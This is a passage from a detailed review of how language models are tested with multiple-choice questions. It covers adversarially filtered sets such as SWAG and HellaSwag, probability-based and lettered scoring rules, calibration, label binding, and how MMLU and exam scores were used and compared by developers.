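5. Divide the questions again, train the classifier again and make more replacements, until its accuracy stops falling.
6. Show online workers the real ending together with five of the remaining machine-written ones. Keep the real ending as the gold answer only if a worker ranks it first or second, and drop any distractor that the worker ranks first or calls gibberish.

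Because the questions were randomly divided again in every round, the classifier was always tested on questions it had not been trained on in that round. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance level. It was built to detect style, such as an ending's length, word choice and predictability, and could not detect whether the ending made sense. The filter was therefore supposed to remove stylistic cues and leave the difference in meaning.

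The finished set had 113,000 questions with four options each and cost $23,000, or about 20 cents a question. The word-counting classifier that had done well on the inference set scored only 29.0% on SWAG, close to the 25% expected by chance. The best network that Zellers and colleagues tried scored 59.2%. On 100 questions, the majority answer of five workers was correct 88% of the time. But one network scored about 43% from the endings alone, a sign that they still contained cues to the right answer.

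### BERT's score on SWAG and the making of HellaSwag

SWAG came out in August 2018. By October BERT had scored 86.3% on it, less than two points below people. The human score was based on only 100 questions and has a standard error of about 3 points, so the two were practically level. *The New York Times* reported the result under the headline "Finally, a Machine That Can Finish Your Sentence".

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated how BERT had done it. They trained and tested it on damaged versions of SWAG. When they removed the first caption, leaving only the endings, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 74.8%. When they kept the caption but shuffled the words within each ending, it fell by less than ten points. With both changes, BERT still scored 60.4%, higher than the best earlier network's score on the intact questions.

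BERT had learned much of this from SWAG itself. It needed only 64 training questions to beat that earlier network, but at least 16,000 to come close to human performance. Zellers and colleagues concluded that most of what it learned in fine-tuning was the difference in style between captions written by people and endings written by the language model.

The correction for guessing puts the choices-only results up to 2019 on one scale, as shown below. For the inference set, "chance" is the score for always giving the most common label.

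| Test | What the model did not see | Chance | Accuracy | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG (BERT) | the first caption | 25% | 74.8% | 66% |
| Stanford inference set | the first sentence | 34.3% | 67.0% | 50% |
| Story Cloze Test | the story | 50% | 72.4% | 45% |
| COPA (RoBERTa) | the premise | 50% | 59.6% | 19% |
| School science (Aristo) | the question | 25% | 38% | 17% |

The comparison is rough because the models differ, but the machine-written distractors were the easiest to spot, even after filtering, and a strong model got the least help from the options written by exam authors.

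SWAG's weakness turned out to be the language model that wrote the endings. When Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, however many endings they replaced, because too few of the available endings were convincing. With endings from GPT, a newer OpenAI language model, BERT's accuracy dropped below 30%.

HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the endings and the larger version of BERT to filter them. Besides video captions, it took passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. Filtering lowered BERT's accuracy to 35% when the WikiHow endings were one sentence long, but only to 50% when they were three sentences long, because a longer text gives a classifier more information. It also gives people more chances to notice nonsense, such as the advice in one distractor about driving to stop at a red light for no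 more than two seconds. Zellers and colleagues chose two-sentence endings. BERT then scored about 40%, and people found the questions almost trivial.

The final set had 70,000 questions. After training on HellaSwag's own questions, BERT scored 47.3% on the test portion, while people scored 95.6%. BERT's accuracy was about five points lower on activities that did not occur in the training questions, such as sharpening knives, than on familiar ones. A copy of BERT trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, so training on 73,000 similar questions helped little when a better text generator produced the endings.

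### Hard for one model or hard in general

Filtering with BERT selects the questions that BERT gets wrong, so a low score for BERT is partly a result of the filtering, just as the search program's score of nearly zero on ARC's Challenge set was. The set may test for BERT's particular weaknesses rather than for common sense.

Zellers and colleagues had some evidence against this. Every other model they tried did worse on HellaSwag than BERT, including the earlier network that had led on SWAG, whose score fell from 59% to 33%. But these models were all weaker than BERT, so it is not surprising that endings that misled BERT misled them too. A model stronger than the filter would be a better test. The researchers could not get one in early 2019, so they weakened the filter instead. On WikiHow questions filtered with the smaller version of BERT, the larger version, with three times as many parameters,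 scored 63%. On questions filtered with the larger version itself, it scored about 41%. Workers had not checked either set.

So roughly 20 points of the difficulty depended on the filter being as strong as the model under test. Zellers and colleagues stressed, however, that 63% was still far below human accuracy. Extrapolating from the scores of existing models, they estimated that without better methods, matching people on HellaSwag would take more than 100,000 years of training on a single graphics processor. Better methods arrived later in 2019, when RoBERTa, which is about the same size as the larger BERT, scored about 85%.

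The way the researchers chose the questions also widened the gap between BERT and people. The filter removed endings that BERT could recognize as wrong, and workers then removed endings that confused people. Before the workers' checks, people had scored only 60% on the part that came from video captions. Some machine-written endings had fooled BERT because they were reasonable. After several rounds of replacements, with only the 25,000 clearest caption questions kept, the human score on that part rose to 94%. Because the questions were selected to produce a gap, the 48-point difference doesn't show how far BERT lagged behind people on everyday situations in general. Later audits found that the workers' checks had still left many ungrammatical or otherwise faulty questions in HellaSwag.

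Two other question sets from 2019, WinoGrande and PIQA, used a milder filter that deletes whole questions instead of looking for harder distractors. It trains many simple classifiers on a language model's numerical summaries of the questions and removes the questions they answer correctly too often. WinoGrande, by Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues, has about 44,000 pronoun questions in the style of the Winograd Schema Challenge, written by online workers. The best model scored between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on how many training questions it got, while people scored 94%. In PIQA, by Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, each question gives a practical goal, such as separating an egg yolk from the white with a plastic bottle, and two ways of going about it. RoBERTa scored 77% and people scored 95%. Guessing gets 50% on both sets.

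The milder filter can still be biased towards the weaknesses of the model that supplies the summaries, which was RoBERTa for WinoGrande and BERT for PIQA. Its advantage is that people wrote all the options, so a model cannot gain by telling human writing from machine writing. However, the researchers paid for many questions that they then discarded.

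## Scoring options by probability, without training on the test, 2018 to 2024

From 2018, researchers increasingly tested models without fine-tuning them, so the models could not learn cues from a test's own questions. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so researchers could use a model trained only to predict text and count the option it scored as most probable as its answer. They had to decide which probability to compare, and the choice could change a score by 20 points or more.

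### From Winograd sentences to few-shot prompting

In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, Trinh and Le (2018) scored options by probability on the Winograd Schema Challenge. For the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", they replaced "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase". They used a language model to compute the probability of each version and took the answer from the more probable one.

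They tried two scores. The full score is the probability of the whole sentence. The partial score covers only the words after the replaced pronoun, so it compares how probable "is too big" is after each candidate. The full score also includes the probability of the candidate itself, which the model assigns before reaching the word that determines the answer. In one example, Paul tries to call George, but "he" isn't available. The full score picks Paul, while the partial score correctly picks George. With a single model, partial scoring got 56.4% and full scoring 53.8%, a difference of only seven questions out of 273. On another set of 60 pronoun questions, the full score did better.

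The best earlier system, which used databases of common knowledge, scored 52.8%. Trinh and Le reached 61.5% by combining ten models, and 63.7% after adding four more that they trained on about a million web documents. With a standard error of about 3 points, that is clearly above the 50% expected by chance. However, the test influenced the training, because Trinh and Le chose those documents for their overlap with the wording of the questions, though not the answers.

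Researchers next turned to prompting, which means writing the input so that its natural continuation is the answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues, in *Surface Form Competition* (2021), credit OpenAI's 2019 work on GPT-2 with popularising it. For instance, GPT-2 produces a summary if "TL;DR" follows a passage. OpenAI's researchers extended this to few-shot prompting with GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). A few-shot prompt contains, say, five questions with their correct answers, then the new question and the word "Answer:". The examples show the model what kind of answer to give without changing its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so the same model could take every test.

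### Three ways to score an option

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the cloze format with a school question about which material makes up most of the Earth's core. The prompt is the question followed by "Answer:", and the researcher measures the probability the model assigns to each of "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" as the next words. The prompt doesn't list these options, even though the question still contains the phrase "which of the following materials".

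An option may have several tokens, and its probability is the product of theirs. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For an option with tokens t₁ to tₙ after a question q, the total log probability is

total = log P(t₁ | q) + log P(t₂ | q, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

Each term is zero or negative, so every extra token tends to lower the total, and the rule favours short options. One remedy is to divide by length:

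average = total / n.

Models split text into tokens differently, so the same option may count as three tokens for one model and five for another. Dividing the option's log-probability by its number of characters avoids this. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes a version that divides by bytes, the units in which computers store text, for the same reason.

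The third rule subtracts how probable the option would have been anyway:

gain = log P(option | question) − log P(option | neutral prompt).

The neutral prompt contains no question and may be just the word "Answer:". The difference measures how much the question raises or lowers the option's probability.

Suppose option A has one token with a log probability of −2.0, and option B has four tokens whose log probabilities total −4.0. After the neutral prompt, A's total is −1.5 and B's is −9.0.

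| Rule | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −2.0 | −4.0 | A |
| Average per token | −2.0 | −1.0 | B |
| Question minus neutral prompt | −0.5 | +5.0 | B |

In ordinary probabilities, A has 13.5% and B has 1.8%, so A scores higher on the total. But A is a common phrase, which the model would give 22% without the question. The question makes A less probable and B about 150 times more probable. The model is the same in all three rows, so whether it gets the mark depends only on the researcher's scoring rule.

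GPT-3's developers mostly used the average per token, but switched to the neutral prompt for ARC, RACE and OpenBookQA, a set of 500 school science questions. For its Llama models, Meta usually divided each option's score by its number of characters. Public leaderboards later had problems because their software applied different rules.

### Different wordings of one answer

Holtzman and colleagues explained why an option's probability can be a poor guide to whether the model treats it as correct. In their example, a CommonsenseQA question about what someone who wants to submerge himself in water should use, the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub" or "a bathtub", which are sensible answers but not among the options. Because the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 100%, this leaves less for "whirlpool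 bath", an effect the researchers called surface form competition. "Cup" may also score well simply because it is a common word.

Their correction is the third rule with a neutral prompt chosen to suit each test. The prompt was "? the answer is:" for CommonsenseQA and "because" for COPA's questions about causes. The table gives results for the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters, with no solved examples in the prompt. The "No question" column shows the accuracy of picking the option that is most probable after the neutral prompt alone.

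| Test | Chance | No question | Total | Average per token | Corrected for neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 10.6% | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 16.3% | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA | 50% | 56.0% | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| Story Cloze Test | 50% | 51.9% | 79.3% | 83.1% | 84.0% |
| ARC, Challenge set | 25% | 22.6% | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| ARC, Easy set | 25% | 36.2% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
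| HellaSwag | 25% | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

On OpenBookQA, the correction scored almost 25 points higher than the total probability. For each of eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, it had the best or joint best score on more than 60% of the 16 question sets. Its score on COPA was slightly above the 87.7% that RoBERTa had reached after fine-tuning, though the two scores came from different halves of COPA's questions.

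The "No question" column, which is effectively a choices-only test without any training, helps explain the exceptions. Accuracy in this column is far below chance on OpenBookQA, so the gold answers there tend to be unusual phrases, and correcting for unusual wording helps a lot. On HellaSwag and ARC's Easy set, the gold answers tend to be the more natural phrases, so the correction removes their advantage and lowers the score. Holtzman and colleagues noticed that many wrong endings in HellaSwag are strange whatever comes before them. A high score under the average rule may therefore come partly from the same machine-written style that BERT had picked up on.

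To test their explanation, they flipped COPA's questions. The original asks the model to continue "The bar closed because" with either "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". The flipped version starts with "It was crowded so" or "It was 3 AM so", and scores the words "the bar closed" after each. Both options are now scored on the same words, as in Trinh and Le's partial score, so different wordings no longer compete. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the option's log probability from about −16 to −20 in the original version, making it about 55 times less probable, but made almost no difference to the score in the flipped version.

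All three rules necessarily gave identical accuracy on the flipped questions, because any adjustment divides by the same length or subtracts the same number for both options. Comparing the total rule's scores on the two versions is more informative. If competing wordings had been lowering its scores, it should do better on the flipped version. It did better for four of the eight models, tied for one and did worse for three, including the largest, which fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The flipped sentences are less natural, which may have reduced accuracy somewhat, but the experiment still gives only weak support to the claim that surface form competition was the main cause of the total rule's lower scores on the original questions.

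A follow-up, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), tested six models, including several versions of GPT-3. It found that moving probability from unlisted wordings to the listed options doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

### Showing the options with letters

None of these rules lets the model compare the options with each other or deal properly with "none of the above". They also take four runs of the model for a question with four options, or eight with the neutral prompt. The letter format, which shows all the options together, needs only one run. Each label is usually one token, so the options' length and unusual wording no longer affect the scores.

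DeepMind had already used this format for a few tests of its models Gopher and Chinchilla. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) argued for using it in general. They also identified an ability it requires, called label binding, which is connecting each label with the option beside it. GPT-3 often failed at this. Given pizza, a lollipop and French beans in that order, it chose A, and it chose A again when the researchers swapped the pizza and the beans.

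They measured label binding by asking each question with its options in every possible order. Four options have 24 orders. If a model picks the same option in 18 of them, whatever its label, it scores 75% for that question. A model that always answers A scores 25%, because each option comes first in six of the 24 orders. The score doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so a model that consistently picks the same wrong option scores 100%.

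On 100 OpenBookQA questions, GPT-2 was close to 25%. GPT-3 did better, but only about half as well as two models that OpenAI had made by training it further, Codex on program code and the largest InstructGPT to follow instructions. Code often refers to items by a name or a number, which may be good practice for label binding. But training on code alone was not enough, since a version of GPT-2 trained on code was hardly better than the original.

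The best format depended on this ability. On all 500 OpenBookQA questions, GPT-3 scored 57.4% with the best cloze rule and 41.4% with letters, while Codex scored 65.6% with the best cloze rule and 83.0% with letters. Robinson and colleagues then tried Codex on 20 datasets. Letters raised its accuracy by an average of 8.3 points with no examples in the prompt, 12.2 points with one and 9.7 points with as many as would fit. In that last setting, its score on ARC's Challenge set rose from 66.6% to 86.1%. The comparison gave the cloze format an advantage, because for each dataset they chose the cloze rule that scored best on the test itself.

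The letter format scored lower than the cloze rules on four of the 20 datasets, including PIQA and WinoGrande. Three of the four mostly have very short answers, for which wording and length matter less. The researchers also put random capitals into the options of three other datasets, which lowered scores by an average of 12.4 points under the cloze rules but only 1.3 with the letter format.

Robinson and colleagues concluded that earlier tests had underestimated language models. That conclusion is fair for a test meant to resemble a school exam, where pupils also see the options. But part of the gain probably comes from ruling options out, which the cloze format doesn't allow. According to Balepur and colleagues, the letter format soon became standard.

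### How well label probabilities match accuracy

The probabilities of the labels also indicate the model's confidence. If they are well calibrated, answers to which the model assigns 80% are right about 80% of the time. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a model that assigns 25% to each of four options on every question is perfectly calibrated but does no better than chance.

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that the probabilities Google's T5 gave to candidate answers often did not match how often those answers were right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues got much better results with the letter format in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on several large collections of questions. To measure calibration, they sorted the predictions into ten equal groups by confidence and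 compared each group's average probability with its share of right answers. For the largest models, the two nearly matched, even on questions designed to mislead. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt.

Kadavath and colleagues considered it crucial to give the model the options. Otherwise, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would split the probability of one answer, and neither figure would reflect the model's confidence in it.

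When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell considerably. The largest model chose that option too rarely, even with 20 solved examples. This suggests that its good calibration came more from comparing concrete options than from judging each one by itself. However, it was also fairly well calibrated when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false, though it was overconfident when its probabilities were near 0 or 1.

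The other change was further training on people's ratings of the model's replies, a common way to turn a language model into a chatbot. It made the models much too confident. Dividing the log probabilities by 2.5, then rescaling the resulting probabilities to add up to 100%, corrected most of the overconfidence. If a model gives 97% to one label and 1% to each of the other three, this lowers the 97% to about 68%. The same divisor worked on three tests.

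All these figures depend on how much probability the model gives the labels. Software usually compares only the permitted answers and rescales their probabilities, even if the model was about to write something else. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show an extreme case in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. A model had to choose one of five numbers, but the prompt also quoted a multiple-choice question, and the model began to answer that question instead. The five numbers had a combined probability of about 5 in a trillion, yet the scoring rule still returned a result. Guo and colleagues recommend checking the combined probability. Even when it is high, the most probable label can differ from the model's written answer.

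### Models that cannot use letters yet

A small model, or a large one early in its training, can score above chance on questions in the cloze format and still score near chance on the same questions in the letter format. The cloze format relies on continuing a text, which the model is trained to do from the start. The letter format also requires label binding, or matching each option to its letter, which the model may learn much later.

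Gu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tested one of the institute's own models throughout its training on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Until the model had processed about 400 billion tokens, it did no better than chance when answering with letters, while its cloze score was already above chance and rising. The letter score then overtook the cloze score, which levelled off. The researchers found a similar pattern across 15 finished models. On ARC's Challenge set, the eight weakest were near chance with letters but above it in the cloze format. The strongest, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% in the cloze format.

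Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, separated label binding from knowledge with a test that gives the answer in the prompt. The prompt states that corn is yellow, then asks what colour corn is. Every model tested always wrote the correct colour when it could answer in words. Some did badly when they had to give the letter beside the colour instead, so the format must have caused those errors. Several others had perfect or nearly perfect scores on the colour test but did much worse on MMLU and HellaSwag, where the difficulty came from the questions themselves.

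Researchers were using both formats under the same test names. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had a published score of 60.2% on ARC's Challenge set in the cloze format and another of 78.6% with letters, both with 25 solved examples. Gu and colleagues designed OLMES, a standard for running ten common tests, to prevent such confusion. Its main rules are:

- Run every model in both formats and report the better score.
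- Use the same five solved examples for each test, chosen so that the correct letters are balanced.
- In the cloze format, use the neutral prompt for ARC's Challenge set, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. Divide by characters for five other tests, including HellaSwag and MMLU, and use the total for the remaining two.

The researchers picked the cloze rules largely by comparing scores across the 15 models. On average, the prescribed rule came within about a point of the best rule for each model. The institute followed the standard for its next models, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes.

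Taking the better of a model's cloze and letter scores is a sensible way to compare a weak model with a strong one, but it can exaggerate progress. Under OLMES, one of the institute's models scored 46.4% on ARC's Challenge set using the cloze format, and its successor scored 66.9% using letters. Some of the 20-point gain may therefore reflect the newer model's ability to answer by letter rather than a better knowledge of science.

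The choice also matters to developers who train small models to decide which text to use for a large one. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared ways of testing 26 models with 2 billion parameters each. They preferred methods whose scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. The cloze format won 76% of its comparisons with other formats, and the letter format won 20%. For three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the gap narrowed to 61% against 38%. For the small models, recording the probability of the gold answer was also much more informative than counting right answers, because accuracy doesn't change until the gold answer overtakes every distractor.

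In one example from Qian and colleagues, two testing methods that differed in format and several other settings ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders. The text collection that came first under one method came last under the other. Qian and colleagues acknowledge, however, that steady scores are not necessarily valid. The question of format was still open in 2026, when *Models Know Models Best* ran 22 models through eight tests in both formats.

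### How the label is chosen inside the model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, partly through attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. Researchers have used these numbers to find out where in a model the choice of answer letter is determined.

Wiegreffe and colleagues ran each question twice, with the correct option first at A and then at B. They copied the model's internal values for the last token at one layer from the second run into the first, and checked whether the answer changed from A to B. In a 32-layer version of the Allen Institute's Olmo model, copying layer 24 switched the answer, while copying much earlier layers did not. Attention was mostly responsible for the choice of letter, and later layers mainly made that letter more probable. The researchers used only questions that the model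 got right in both arrangements, so the result describes how the model correctly matches an answer to its letter and may not explain why it sometimes fails.

With the labels Q, Z, R and X, the same model first favoured A, B, C or D internally and switched to the labels in the prompt only in later layers, so a habit of using A to D evidently plays some part. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reports something similar for Chinchilla. The parts of its attention that pick out the correct letter seem to use both the option's place in the list and the letter itself.

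To find out when a model chooses its answer, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained simple classifiers to predict the answer from the model's internal numbers at different points in the prompt. The classifiers could already do this right after the last option, before the model reached the word "Answer". The researchers then shuffled the labels but left the options in the same order. Right after the last option, the classifiers still identified the winning option's position in the list, but not its new letter. Close to the answer, they identified the letter but no longer the position. The two models studied thus appear to choose an option first and look up its label afterwards, so a wrong letter can come from a mistake at either step.

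## MMLU and exam scores as headline results, 2020 to 2024

Massive Multitask Language Understanding, or MMLU, is a set of 15,908 exam questions in 57 subjects, each with four options. Dan Hendrycks, then a graduate student at Berkeley, and his colleagues released it in September 2020. It used the letter format and few-shot prompting from the start. By 2024, the chief executives of Google and Meta were quoting their models' scores on it.

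### Questions, prompt and human scores

In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) wanted a test that would stay difficult for longer than earlier ones. Models had matched human scores on two collections of language tasks within about a year of each one's release. They were also getting close on commonsense tests such as HellaSwag, which cover abilities that almost every child has. The models had been trained on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, but no existing test covered much of what they might have learned from them.

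Students collected the MMLU questions by hand from free web pages. Some are practice questions for the US medical licensing exam or for the Graduate Record Examination, which American graduate schools use in admissions. The subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law, and include marketing, nutrition and prehistory. One high-school mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, …, 100, with the choices 75, 76, 22 and 23. The correct answer is 76, but someone who subtracts 25 from 100 and forgets to count both ends would choose 75.

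MMLU has five solved examples for each subject. Across all subjects, another 1,540 questions are for adjusting settings, and 14,079 make up the test. The prompt names the subject and gives up to five solved examples before the new question. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately provided no large training set.

Online workers without special training scored 34.5%, about 10 points above chance. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the expert level of 89.8%, which companies later quoted, without testing a group of experts. Where an exam had published results, they used the accuracy of a candidate at the 95th percentile, about 87% for the medical licensing exam. Elsewhere they made "an educated guess". The figure therefore estimates how top candidates would score if each answered only questions in their own field.

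### Scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4

The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% with five examples, or 25% after correction for guessing. The three smaller versions scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, no better than chance. GPT-3's knowledge was also uneven. It scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, and did better on college medicine (47.4%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%). On a question about how many chromosomes a human body cell has, it assigned 97.5% probability to 23, which is the number of pairs.

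The smaller models may have known more than their scores suggest, because the letter format also requires a model to match each option to its letter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* found that a small version of Chinchilla beat chance on MMLU questions only when the researchers scored the text of the options rather than the letters. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that performance improved more steadily with model size on other tests. Some of the sudden jump on MMLU probably came from the letter format.

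The table gives MMLU scores for the best-known models of the next three years. DeepMind's figures for Gopher and Chinchilla come from *Scaling Language Models* (2021) and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). The figure for Google's PaLM comes from *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's report on its first Llama models. The others come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and Google's *Gemini* (2023). A reasoning chain is a solution the model writes out before giving its answer.

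| Model | Date of score | Prompting | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | September 2020 | five examples | 43.9% | 25% |
| Gopher | December 2021 | five examples | 60.0% | 47% |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | five examples | 67.6% | 57% |
| PaLM | April 2022 | five examples | 69.3% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | five examples | 86.4% | 82% |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | five examples | 83.7% | 78% |
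| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 32 reasoning chains | 90.04% | 87% |

MMLU scores rose much faster than forecasters expected. In September 2021, 73 forecasters on a prediction website estimated on average that the best score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Gopher passed the first figure six months early, and Chinchilla passed the second 15 months early. By June 2023, GPT-4's score was 23 points above the forecast.

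The gains were also uneven across subjects. Chinchilla scored over 90% in four subjects, including sociology and international law, but did worse than Gopher in college mathematics, econometrics and formal logic. Training on books and academic papers seems to have mattered a good deal. Meta's largest Llama model scored 63.4%, and its developers suggested that it scored below Chinchilla and PaLM because it had trained on only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while those models had trained on up to 2 terabytes of books. But a brief round of training on following instructions then raised Llama's score to 68.9%. That training is unlikely to have taught the model much law or medicine, so it probably helped the model use what it had already learned.

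### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

Google presented Gemini Ultra in December 2023 as the first model to reach the level of human experts on MMLU. Its report compares the score of 90.04% with a previous best of 86.4%, which was GPT-4's score with five examples. Google had used a much heavier procedure for its own model:

1. The model writes 32 separate reasoning chains for each question.
2. If enough of them agree, the most common answer counts. Google chose the required level of agreement for each model using the validation questions, which are separate from the test.
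3. If too few agree, the program ignores the chains and takes the answer the model finds most probable without reasoning.

Google also ran GPT-4 this way, and an appendix to its report compares simpler methods. With the two published five-example scores, there are four comparisons in which both models used the same kind of prompting.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
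| Five examples, as each developer reported | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4, by 2.7 points |
| Most probable answer, in Google's runs | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4, by 0.2 |
| Most common answer of 32 chains | 85.0% | about 87.3% | GPT-4, by about 2.3 |
| 32 chains, with step 3 as a fallback | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini Ultra, by 2.75 |

Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 only with the procedure Google had devised. Reasoning chains alone raised Gemini Ultra's score by one point, and the fallback added another five. GPT-4 gained about three points from the chains and nothing more from the fallback. With 14,079 questions, the standard error of each score is only about 0.3 points, so chance in the selection of questions does not explain the larger leads in the table, which depend on the method.

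The claim that Gemini Ultra outperformed human experts was even weaker. Its margin over them was 0.24 points, about one standard error, and the experts' score of 89.8% was partly a guess.

Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier*, published on 12 December 2023, reported a score of 90.10% for GPT-4. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, used Medprompt, a method it had developed for medical questions, which combines the answers from several runs of the model. Five runs per question gave 89.1% and 20 runs gave 89.56%. A version that also mixed in simpler prompts reached 90.10%, ahead of Gemini Ultra by the equivalent of about eight questions. The work took a couple of days. GPT-4's published scores now ranged from 84.2% to 90.10%, a spread of about six points, which is more than twice the largest gap between the two models in the table.

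### Why companies quoted it

MMLU gave companies a single score that was easy to produce and needed no human judges. Hendrycks and colleagues had considered free-form answers but found them "notoriously difficult to evaluate", with no standard measure. DeepMind similarly liked multiple choice because comparing the probabilities of the options works in any subject. It used the format for all of Gopher's 152 tasks except those that tested how well the model predicted ordinary text.

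MMLU's subjects were also familiar to the public. Roose, in *A.I. Has a Measurement Problem*, a *New York Times* column of April 2024, called MMLU essentially "the SAT for chatbots". According to The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg used the test's name as a unit of measurement when he said that Meta's latest model was "already around 82 MMLU". GPT-4 had scored 96.3% on ARC's Challenge set and 95.3% on HellaSwag, which left little room for higher scores on those older tests. Once a test is widely used, people also want to compare each new model with the last one. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told The Markup that this makes it hard to replace even a poor test.

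A model's average MMLU score can depend on whether every question or every subject counts equally. About 6% of the questions come from one subject, moral scenarios, which has more than three times as much weight when questions count equally as when subjects do. Each of its questions describes two actions, such as claiming a stomach ache to leave work early and locking one's sleeping parents' gun safe, and asks which are clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. GPT-3 did especially badly on this subject, and Chinchilla did worse on it than Gopher. Later audits also found errors in MMLU's answer key.

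Hendrycks told Roose that he had created the test because he was alarmed by how quickly models were improving and wanted other researchers to take this progress more seriously, not for bragging rights. He estimated that MMLU had "another year or two of shelf life", and harder sets such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro soon took over much of its role.

### Exam marks and professional work

In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* reported that GPT-3.5 got 50.3% on a practice version of the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam, which nearly every state requires lawyers to pass. It predicted that a language model would soon pass that part. Three months later, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, including the written parts, a score it said was in the top 10% of test-takers.

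GPT-4's ranking on the bar exam depended on the comparison group. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises a reanalysis by Eric Martínez, who put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people taking the exam in July and the 45th percentile of those who qualified as lawyers. On the written parts alone, it was at the 15th percentile of qualified lawyers. The multiple-choice questions therefore raised its overall ranking, but the written parts, which include drafting documents, are closer to what lawyers do.

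OpenAI's other results show a similar split. GPT-4 got the top mark on nine of the Advanced Placement exams that American high-school pupils take for college credit, including biology and US history, but only 2 out of 5 on each of the two English exams. It solved 3 of 45 hard programming problems. These tests differ in subject as well as format, so format can explain only part of the contrast.

A high score on professional exam questions is good evidence that a model can recall many rules and facts and apply them to a short written case. One law question in MMLU concerns a salesman who ignores a warning sign and is injured by an explosive buried in the driveway. The question supplies every relevant fact, and one of the four options gives the correct legal reasoning. A practising lawyer would first have to find out what happened and work out which facts mattered. Narayanan told The Markup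 that lawyers don't answer bar exam questions all day. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, likewise calls GPT-4's result impressive but of limited use for predicting how the model would handle real legal problems.

Exam boards can infer more from a person's score than from a model's because they know more about the person. Most American states require at least seven years of higher education before the bar exam, including three at law school. The exam is a final check on someone who has already shown many other skills, some of which a model with the same score may lack. Low scores are easier to interpret. If a model can match letters to options but does little better than chance on professional law, it is probably not ready to give legal advice.

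### Medicine, languages, images, truthfulness and hazardous knowledge

Developers used scores on medical exams as evidence of medical knowledge. In late 2023, a prompting method called Medprompt took GPT-4 past 90% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US licensing exam. *From Medprompt to o1* later reported that o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, did much better on medical questions without special prompting, and that solved examples in the prompt lowered its scores. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, warned in The Markup's article that people might take such a score as a credential and ask a chatbot for medical advice. A Google spokesperson agreed in the same article that doing well on a benchmark "is not enough".

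To test GPT-4 in other languages, OpenAI machine-translated MMLU. In 24 of 26 languages, including Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, GPT-4 scored higher than the best earlier models had in English. OpenAI took this as a sign that GPT-4's abilities carried over to languages with much less text to learn from. But translated questions about US law still test knowledge of US law, so other researchers collected local exams. C-Eval, which Yuzhen Huang and colleagues released in 2023, has 13,948 questions from Chinese exams in 52 subjects and is meant to test a model's knowledge in a Chinese setting.

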